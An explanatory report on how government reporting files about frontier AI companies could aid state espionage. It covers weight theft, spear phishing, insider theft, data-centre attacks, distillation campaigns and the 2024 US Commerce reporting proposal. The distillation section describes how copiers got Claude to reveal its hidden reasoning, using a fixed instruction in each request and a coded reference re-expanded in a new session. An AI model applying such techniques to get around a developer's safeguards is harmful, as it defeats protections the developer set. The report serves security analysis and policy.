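# Government Records on AI Companies as a Route for State-Sponsored Espionage

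## How a government record could lead to a breach at an AI company

A frontier AI company is one that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since the early 2020s, several governments have begun asking these companies what they are training, which computers they are using, how their models did in safety tests, and how well they guard those models. A reporting regime is a law, rule or agreement under which companies provide this information. A company file is everything that one government body holds on one company, regardless of which rule it was collected under.

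Officials have ordinary reasons for wanting these files. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed a central government database of frontier models, and pointed out that regulators already keep comparable registers for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material. They also warned that the contents would be "valuable to malicious actors", and that the database would need protection against both physical and digital attack. Foreign intelligence services are the malicious actors with the most patience and money, and for them the danger runs through three steps:

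1. **Collection.** A government body gathers sensitive information on AI companies.
2. **Theft.** An intruder copies that information from the government's systems.
3. **Use.** The stolen information makes entry into a company easier, or better aimed.

Each step needs its own evidence, and there is less of it at each later step. Collection is fairly easy to check because laws and reporting forms are public, though these forms only show what companies must file, and an agency may hold more or less than that. Theft is harder to check. In December 2026, US officials suspected hackers tied to China of entering systems at several agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reported that investigators had not established whether the hackers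 obtained anything particularly sensitive. An intruder inside an agency may never reach its files on AI companies, if it has any.

An attacker's use of stolen government records is the hardest step to document. Spies do not disclose their sources, and a company that catches an intruder may never learn how he picked the employee he deceived. Much of the support for this step is expert judgement about what would help an attacker. Companies' conduct also supports it. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security controls so that attackers have less to exploit. This is decent evidence that defenders think such details matter, but not that anyone has stolen them from a government and used them.

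A government record adds to a company's risk only as far as stealing it makes a breach more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign service has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a government's file on an AI company over ten years, and that having the file would raise the service's chance of breaking into the company from 20 to 25 per cent. The file then adds 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 percentage points, to the company's risk. If everything in the file were already on the company's website, the file would add no risk.

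### What a spy would want

A frontier AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers adjusted during training on huge quantities of data until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" because they carry the result of all the data, methods and computing power used to produce them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

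A company can replace a stolen password, but it cannot revoke stolen model weights, because the copy runs on the thief's machines without ever contacting the developer. The company cannot switch the copy off or monitor its use, and the thief can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in. RAND cited press reports of leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and judged that at least one of these leaks, perhaps both, made a leading model of the day impossible to recover. Afterwards, the developer can do little except build a better model and let the stolen one go out of date. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy a little easier to notice as it is being transferred out.

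Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, are far less bulky than weights, and a thief can take them in a document, in code or in conversation. RAND noted that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need to read its weights, and that the architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer". A state with its own chips and engineers might prefer the methods to the weights, because good methods improve every model it trains afterwards.

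Government records may also describe models and test results that the company has not released. Kwon and Casper (2026) wrote in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. Some internal systems can also read the company's private code or start training runs. A thief would presumably prefer one of these systems to the public product, but would first need to know that it exists, which he could learn from a regulator's file. McKernon and colleagues thought test results could also give malicious actors insight into how to misuse a model or exploit its security weaknesses.

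A foreign intelligence service that stole a company's plans from a regulator would benefit at the company's expense, even if it never breached the company's own network. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) noted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the way a company divides its computing power could expose its research strategy, or alert competitors to a new training run well before release.

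Staff names, job titles and work addresses have little value as secrets, but spies can use them to reach more valuable information. This is why McKernon and colleagues list the identities of people with access to a model and its training data as hazardous information, along with the locations of the hardware. They wrote that either the people or the hardware could become a target for "sabotage, harm, or theft".

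### How intruders get in

A state-sponsored actor is a hacking group that works for a government or with its direction or support. Outsiders can rarely prove the link. Anthropic described an espionage campaign against Ukrainian targets but said only that the group's methods were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-based group, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

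Such groups are a different class of opponent from ordinary criminals. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) compared advanced AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities, already "targeted by rival intelligence services" while the law treats them as ordinary businesses. That is an opinion piece, but RAND's expert estimates give some idea of the gap in strength. In a press release on its study, RAND (2024) gave the example of an attacker who tries to find and exploit an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success; the best-resourced state would have more than 80 per cent. (RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade how strong an attacker a company's protection of its weights can withstand.)

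If these estimates are right, the strongest states can probably get in by that route anyway, so a stolen government file would not raise their chances on it by much. It might help a moderately skilled group more. But even a very capable service would still have to find out which of several thousand employees to approach, or which building houses the training run, and a good file could save it some of that searching.

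An attacker can use what that search finds for spear phishing, which is sending a deceptive message written for a particular person to obtain a password or install malicious software. Unlike ordinary phishing, which sends the same message to thousands of people, it requires studying the target first, and AI now does part of that work. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that an Iranian-backed group used Google's Gemini model to research potential victims and then wrote convincing emails from their biographies. A North Korean-backed group used Gemini to map job specifications at companies it planned to attack. Much of this material is public, but a government file on the company could add private details, such as which engineer has access to the model weights.

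In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker enters an organisation through a supplier, contractor or piece of software it trusts. For instance, an attacker might slip malicious code into a small software firm's update, which the target then installs. AI companies have many such suppliers because they rent data centres, buy chips and depend on a great deal of outside software. An attacker who obtains a government record naming these suppliers can use it to choose which ones to target.

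Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require a break-in. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) described it as a legitimate and useful research technique that Chinese companies have used for large-scale extraction by sending millions of requests to American models. The resulting model imitates some of the original's abilities, but the copier never obtains the original's weights. Because distillation uses the answers a model gives to users, a regulator's files would be of little use to the copier. Reports of distillation are therefore good evidence that foreign companies want American AI capability, but they do little to show that anyone would go through a government to get it.

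### What governments gather

Aggregation is the gathering of records in one place, so that one breach exposes many companies or reveals what no single record shows. For example, a burglar can plan a burglary if he knows that a family owns good silver, where they live, and when they will be on holiday. Any one of these facts alone would tell him little.

The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would do both. Each entry would give the developer's details, the size and general design of the model, the computing power and data behind it, the type of hardware, the developer's test results and a description of the security protecting the model's key components. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which would keep the information useful to regulators and also to a thief. A single database would hold the entries for every qualifying company. McKernon and colleagues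 recognised the risk and wanted access restricted to approved officials. They also wanted the registry to practise data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the information its stated purposes require.

Governments hold, or might hold, three kinds of data that bear on AI, and they carry quite different risks.

**Records about companies and their models** are the most direct concern. They include registry entries, test results, descriptions of security measures and incident reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* covered a suggestion that US companies be required to report the most serious AI incidents to the federal government. These records would vary widely in how much they reveal. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, companies submit confidential summaries of risk but keep the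 underlying test data, according to Kwon and Casper. A federal bill from the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and model weights. If an agency stored the weights, a thief could steal the model from the government without having to breach the company.

Charnock and colleagues recommended that companies publish only general summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. This is a sensible way to keep secrets from competitors, but it also gathers the details most useful to an attacker in the regulator's files. Careful drafting can reduce the problem. For example, they asked for the approximate number and seniority of employees who can use a company's internal models, which lets a regulator judge how broad the access is without giving a spear phisher any names to target.

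**Records about chips, data centres and cloud customers** concern hardware, and they often come from the firms that own it, which may not be AI developers. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), US companies would notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large computing jobs that foreign customers run on American-owned cloud services. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked for a registry of any large collection of advanced chips in the United States. Such records need not reveal the content of a model; in the 2025 scheme, an auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use. They are useful to a spy because they give places and times, and more useful if he can match a site and a date to a named company and its staff. One regime can easily collect both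 kinds of record. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed would have covered model development, possession of weights, cybersecurity measures and large computing clusters.

**Pooled public datasets** go in the opposite direction, from government to companies. A government combines information it already has, such as weather observations, satellite images or health statistics, and gives AI companies access to it for training or research. The data describes the country and its people, and contains almost no information about how a company guards its weights. A foreign service might well want to steal the data for its own sake. The link to a company's security is narrower, through the accounts its staff use to reach the data and any files or software they bring back into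 the company's network.

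## How state-sponsored actors have targeted AI companies

Attackers have targeted AI companies by breaking in, sending phishing emails, copying secrets as employees, attacking data centres, and training their own models on the answers of American ones. No one has shown in any public case that they used a government's files to do so. The evidence tying these cases to a state is uneven. In one, a judge found the evidence of a state link insufficient. In others, the link is the targeted company's opinion or has no named witnesses behind it.

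### Intrusion and phishing

The best-known break-in at a frontier AI company was probably not carried out by a state. Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The hacker obtained discussions of methods but no model weights, because they did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

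OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Because they had not called in law enforcement, nobody outside the company was in a position to correct that judgement. If the executives were right, one person without a state's resources obtained some of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably have done the same.

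In October 2024, OpenAI reported a clearer case of foreign targeting. A group called SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspected was based in China, had sent spear-phishing emails to its employees' personal and work addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with a problem and attached a file that supposedly showed it. Opening the file would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes, and it reported no theft.

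OpenAI's attribution was cautious. A group can be based in China without working for the Chinese state, and "suspected" leaves room for error even about the location. Still, this is the most direct public evidence that a group of this kind has gone after the staff of a named frontier AI company. The trick was also fairly crude, since the same email would have suited almost anyone who worked there. (Proofpoint, a security company, has reported phishing of AI policy experts as well.)

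Neither case shows what a state-linked group does once it is inside a technology company. The best recent account of that is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes the campaign against Ukrainian targets by the group resembling Midnight Blizzard. The group's operators exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days reverse-engineering the software and learned its list of hardware parts, which suppliers the firm depended on, and details of an unannounced product. To reach some people indirectly, they broke into at least three providers of hotel guest Wi-Fi and used those networks to offer malware to guests.

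These victims were not frontier AI companies, but the operators wanted much the same information that a regulator might hold on one, such as its suppliers and unreleased products. The operators also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took commercial registry data on more than half a million companies. So at least one group that looks state-linked has stolen company records from a government. Anthropic did not report that the group had used the records against those companies.

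Anthropic knew all this because the operators had used its Claude models for much of the work, so its evidence about what they did is unusually good. It has weaker evidence about whom they worked for, based on their methods, their choice of targets and a Russian-speaking operator.

### Insiders

An employee with access can steal confidential material without tricking anyone into opening a malicious file. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. These systems produce model weights,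 and a rival could use their designs to train many models of its own.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google identity card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Zhisuan said in a document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

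A jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage counts for lack of that proof and left the theft counts standing, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

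Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended to help the Chinese government when he made his uploads, between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding did not apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023. The judge accepted that by then Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", but saw no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with it or that he meant to give it any secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

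Even a conviction for economic espionage would not have shown that China arranged the theft. Ding had argued earlier in the case that the charge could not stand because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated his actions. Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore had to prove less than state sponsorship. The jury thought they had done so, after hearing about the talent programme and about Ding's presentations to investors that cited China's national AI policy, but the judge disagreed.

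On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reported two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put the fine at $25,000. As of October, the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

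On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four firms it connected with Zhisuan's funding: the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates. It said MiraclePlus had provided seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", Associated Press reported. The ministry's claim about the origins of Chinese AI leaves open whether Ding stole the files, which the jury and the judge agreed he did.

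The Ding case is weak evidence of state direction, but it is about the best public evidence of what one trusted employee can remove. Ding copied files for roughly a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies and still had them when he resigned.

A government can also try to place its own people inside a company. The Washington Times (2026) reported that CrowdStrike, an American security company, had found North Korean operators using American front companies and AI-enhanced false identities to gain remote access to technology companies. CrowdStrike traced revenue from North Korea's cyber operations to the country's weapons programmes, so the motive may often be money. The same access would be equally useful for espionage, though the newspaper names no frontier AI company among the victims.

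### Attacks on data centres

In 2025, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI, published a report arguing that all of America's leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who wrote it, researched it for a year. They and former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage visited a data centre run by a major American technology company. TIME saw a redacted version of the report before publication.

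The report's main evidence of actual attacks comes from national security officials and data centre operators, who described two incidents. In the first, someone attacked an AI data centre belonging to a top American technology company and stole intellectual property. In the second, an attacker targeted a particular component at a similar site. Had that attack succeeded, it would have shut down the whole facility for months.

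TIME's account does not identify the companies, the sources, the component or the attackers. It also does not specify the stolen property, which could have been model weights or something much less valuable. It does not attribute either incident to China, although the report as a whole is about Chinese espionage. People who run data centres and work in national security are well placed to know of such incidents, which is a reason to take the claims seriously. But outsiders can't check the claims, and two accounts passed on in conversation can't show how common these attacks are.

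The rest of the report covers possible attacks. It claimed that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, but withheld the details of the method. Many replacement parts come mostly or only from China, and the report predicted that Chinese suppliers would delay them in a crisis. It also cited a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that an attacker could use to steal model weights. One went unfixed for months after someone reported it on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that it was not clear what the claims referred to and that they seemed out of date.

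A saboteur may be able to stop a training run knowing only the building's address and which transformer or generator the site cannot run without, whereas stealing model weights requires getting into a computer system and copying a very large file out of it.

### Distillation

By volume, distillation is by far the largest part of the record. Anthropic made its first disclosure in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. By September, it had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. For five of them, it gave counts:

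| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who copied fastest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The Alibaba figure also overlaps with an earlier one, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in the summer Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. All these numbers come from Anthropic, the target of the copying. It said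 it had high confidence in naming the companies responsible, but only it can count the exchanges.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies copying it got access through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts using false identities and stolen payment cards. Some companies used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to the model.

The most valuable part of an answer is the reasoning the model writes before its conclusion, because a student model learns more from worked steps than from a result. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of this reasoning. Anthropic said Alibaba got around this by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible reply. Moonshot and DeepSeek instead used a coded reference to the hidden reasoning that Claude's replies carried. They opened a new session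 and had Claude turn the reference back into full text.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. One request relayed by DeepSeek contained working login details for a Russian government database. A contractor or official had typed them into a service he trusted, so an American company received a Russian official secret without anyone trying to steal it.

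NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory the same month as Anthropic's report. They named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They dated the campaigns from at least late 2024 and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They were more reserved about the Chinese state's role. Leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported the agencies' view that the government was likely aware of it. Neither description amounts to a claim that these companies act for the state, and Anthropic did not claim that the state had directed them either.

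The Chinese state may still benefit. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cited Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. If distillation improved those models, the military benefited without having to organise the distillation itself.

It is uncertain how much distillation improves the models built with it. The Just Security article, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders have difficulty measuring the gain. Anthropic said its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities mainly based in China of industrial-scale distillation, but he also questioned whether models built this way would be reliable, according to Axios' *U.S.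 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China rejected his accusations. American AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain, because artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

All of these copiers used Claude through the interface that Anthropic sells to the public, though they lied about who they were and some used keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models that it does not offer to the general public. One would expect this if the copiers could only reach models that are on public sale.

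The campaigns show motive, but they don't show that the same companies could break in. If anything, they are slight evidence that the companies couldn't, because a company that already held Claude's weights would have less reason to collect its answers one at a time. That inference doesn't extend to China's intelligence services, which are separate organisations with different skills and might not share what they stole with Alibaba.

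### How often state hackers attack AI companies

CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that China-linked hackers accounted for more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). Neither eWeek nor The Washington Times gives the period the figure covers or the number of intrusions it is based on.

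The figure is China's share of state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies of every kind, which would include firms that make accounting software or run telephone networks, so it does not measure attacks on AI companies specifically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CrowdStrike counted 200 such intrusions and linked 116 of them to China. The share would be 58 per cent even if none of the 116 had been at a frontier AI company. The share can also rise in a year when Chinese hackers carry out fewer intrusions, if intrusions by other countries' hackers fall by a larger proportion.

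CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, which gives it detailed knowledge of them but also a commercial reason to describe them in alarming terms. It told the press that China-linked groups were stealing AI capabilities that they "cannot build fast enough on their own". In eWeek's summary, the report's findings are more tentative: interest in technology, intellectual property and access to the victims' customers appeared to drive the activity, and AI capabilities were likely to be valuable targets. It is reasonable to infer a motive from the choice of victims, but this is weaker evidence than a list of stolen AI files would be.

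Other CrowdStrike findings show more directly how an AI company might lose data. In a supply-chain compromise, hackers linked to North Korea tampered with Axios, a free software package that programmers download about 100 million times a week. Any company whose software includes Axios could have been exposed without being chosen as a target. CrowdStrike also found criminals advertising access to the networks of 277 technology companies, which a state could buy. That number was nearly 30 per cent higher than a year earlier.

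In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group said it had not observed direct attacks by advanced persistent threat groups on frontier models or generative AI products, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). Advanced persistent threat groups are skilled intruders who stay with a target for a long time, usually on behalf of a state. Google had instead seen frequent distillation attempts by private companies and researchers, including one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the full reasoning of its Gemini model.

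Google's statement carries some weight because Google develops frontier models and tracks state hackers across much of the internet. But it is narrow enough that the SweetSpecter case would not necessarily contradict it, because a phishing email to an OpenAI employee is an attack on a person. An intrusion that Google failed to notice would not contradict it either. Google also has a commercial interest in reporting no attacks, because this reassures customers.

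The two companies' findings are compatible, because Chinese hackers can be responsible for most state intrusions at technology companies while few or none of those intrusions reach a frontier model. Google's statement more directly addresses whether states are attacking frontier AI systems. In February 2026, the company said it had not seen them do so.

### Whether a state has stolen model weights

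As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 did not reach its models. OpenAI said it had blocked SweetSpecter's emails, Ding took designs for chips and software, and the distillers collected models' answers. The data centre theft in the Gladstone report could have involved weights, but the version TIME saw did not say that it did. The Meta and Mistral models that RAND cited did leak, though neither leak is known to have involved a state.

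This silence is only modest evidence that no such theft has happened. The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI more than a year later, because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper. A company whose weights were stolen would have stronger reasons to keep quiet, and a government that found out might classify what it knew. The company might also never notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

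Still, model weights are hard to remove unnoticed because the files are so large, and many people at a company would have to know about a serious investigation. Frontier AI companies have also become more willing to publish unflattering facts about attacks on their systems, as the distillation reports show. One or two thefts could well have stayed secret under these conditions, but a long series would have been harder to hide.

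## The 2024 US proposal to collect reports from AI developers

In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring every American company training the largest AI models to report to it quarterly. The rule never took effect, but it is still the clearest example of a plan for a central government file on AI companies, because Commerce published the topics it would ask about and invited comments on how to keep the answers safe.

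President Biden had called for the reports in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition included even models with safeguards against dangerous uses.

The power to compel answers came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. In its Federal Register notice (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would soon build these models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know who was developing the models, how reliable they were and how well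 their developers protected them.

Commerce chose its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is better known for export controls, to collect the reports. The Bureau already surveyed defence suppliers under the Act, but companies had to report only when they received a survey. The new rule would have made quarterly reporting automatic, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*.

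The Bureau began collecting information before it proposed the rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey presumably asked about general performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and the idea of a "pause" in development, because SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wanted changes to how it dealt with each of these. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have reported only what had changed since, so their survey answers would have been the first records in their files.

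### Which companies would have reported

A training run of more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications) would have triggered a report. So would acquiring, developing or coming to possess a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

If one leading AI chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, a cluster would need roughly 100,000 chips to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The number could have been lower, because chips run faster on less precise numbers and the rule did not say which precision to count.

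The two thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would complete a training run at the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20, or a million, seconds, which is about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, an assumed figure, it would take about 29 days.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It could not rule out zero because 10^26 operations was more than developers had used for "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the number to rise as the technology advanced, unless the department raised the thresholds.

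Such a short list would have made a spy's work easier. Someone who breaks into a tax authority has to find the AI companies among millions of other taxpayers, but Commerce would already have identified them. A spy could also copy the files of 15 companies quickly, and a few analysts could read them.

ITIF wanted the reporting thresholds to be based on what a model could do rather than on computing power. MIRI (2024), a research non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepted computing power as the best measure available but noted that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing power, and would not have to report it. MIRI wanted Commerce to update the thresholds regularly for this reason.

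### The reporting schedule

On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have notified Commerce by email of any reportable activity it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent it detailed questions to answer within 30 days. If Commerce found a response incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it. It would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions.

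A company that stopped training large models would still have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report. Even these confirmations would have been useful to a foreign government, which could have learned from them that a leading American company planned no very large training run for the next six months.

The Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each company if there were 15. Industry groups thought this far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that companies would need input from the teams that run their computing infrastructure, build and test their models, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. Each company's draft report would therefore have combined facts that these teams might otherwise have kept apart, and a thief could have tried to steal it from the company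 without breaking into a government system.

### What an intruder could have learned

The proposed rule listed the topics that Commerce's questions had to cover but left the wording for later. The wording would have greatly affected how useful the answers were to a thief. A company asked how it protects its weights might say that it encrypts them and limits access, which would tell a thief almost nothing, but a diagram of the network where it stores them might save him months. Commerce would probably have pressed for something closer to the diagram, because it wanted to judge which models were secure enough for defence products.

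Reports on planned and ongoing training would have shown a foreign intelligence service when a company expected to start training its next large model. The service could have used that date to judge how far behind its own country was. It could also have used it to time an intrusion, since the model's finished weights would not exist until training ended.

Reports on who owned and possessed the weights would have shown an intruder which organisations held copies. These could include a cloud provider whose servers stored a developer's weights. A thief needs only one copy, so a list of holders would have helped him find the one with the weakest protection.

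The answers about physical and cybersecurity protections would probably have been the most useful for planning a break-in. Companies would have described how they protected the training process and the finished weights. Those descriptions might have shown an attacker which methods would probably fail and, from their omissions, which might work. Up to 15 companies would have answered the same questions, so the attacker could also have compared them and started with the weakest.

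Red-team results come from tests in which people try to make a model misbehave or produce something dangerous. Commerce wanted results on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A thief could have used these results to choose which model to steal. The companies' descriptions of their countermeasures could have helped the thief get around those protections.

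The executive order required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of each large computing cluster, but the proposed rule did not list these among its question topics. MIRI asked Commerce to add them explicitly. A building with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide, so an intruder might already have known the address. The intruder would have been less likely to know the cluster's total computing power, or which company was about to use it for a particular training run.

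The proposal also included an open-ended category for other information about safety, reliability or national security, and the listed topics were a minimum. The Bureau planned to collect the information under an existing approval for its industrial surveys. Most of those surveys also cover employment and supply chains, so the files might have included suppliers' names.

The answers would have revealed more together than separately. Suppose a company said in October that it would start a training run in December, named the organisation that would hold the weights and described how that organisation protected them. A thief who also had the cluster's location would know roughly when the weights would exist, where they would be and how they would be protected, though he would still have to get past the security.

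### How Commerce would have protected the reports

Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The rule already included legal protection under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from publishing or disclosing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. This restrains officials but is unlikely to deter hackers working for a foreign government, who are already breaking American law.

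Several industry commenters also asked Commerce to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. An exemption would have prevented competitors from obtaining the reports through a request, but it would not have stopped someone from accessing them with a stolen password. The proposal covered technical security in much less detail.

The proposed rule's most obvious weakness was that companies would have emailed their notifications to Commerce, at an address printed in the rule. The notification alone would have disclosed a company's plans for the next six months. The rule left the method for sending more detailed answers to later instructions. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked Commerce to use a safer channel than email, practise data minimisation, and set out in the rule the security protocols that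 would protect the reports.

Granting the last request would have let companies check the published protocols before trusting Commerce with their secrets, but a very detailed description might also have helped an attacker. Commerce could have named the security standard it would meet, without describing the system.

SIIA warned that emailing an encrypted attachment and sending the password in a separate message creates a serious risk, because an intruder who gets into the inbox can find both. It wanted Commerce to keep the reports in an isolated environment, restrict access to them and make them hard to copy. It suggested a web portal run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as a possible model for collecting the reports. However, hackers had broken into CISA's system for chemical-plant security records in the same month that Commerce issued its survey.

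A published email address would also have helped attackers with spear phishing. They could have sent Commerce a false notification with a malicious attachment, or posed as the Bureau and sent a company follow-up questions with a seven-day deadline. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* suggested that employees worried about their company's conduct should be able to write to the same address. An intruder in that inbox might then have found the names of unhappy employees, whom a foreign intelligence service would especially want to recruit.

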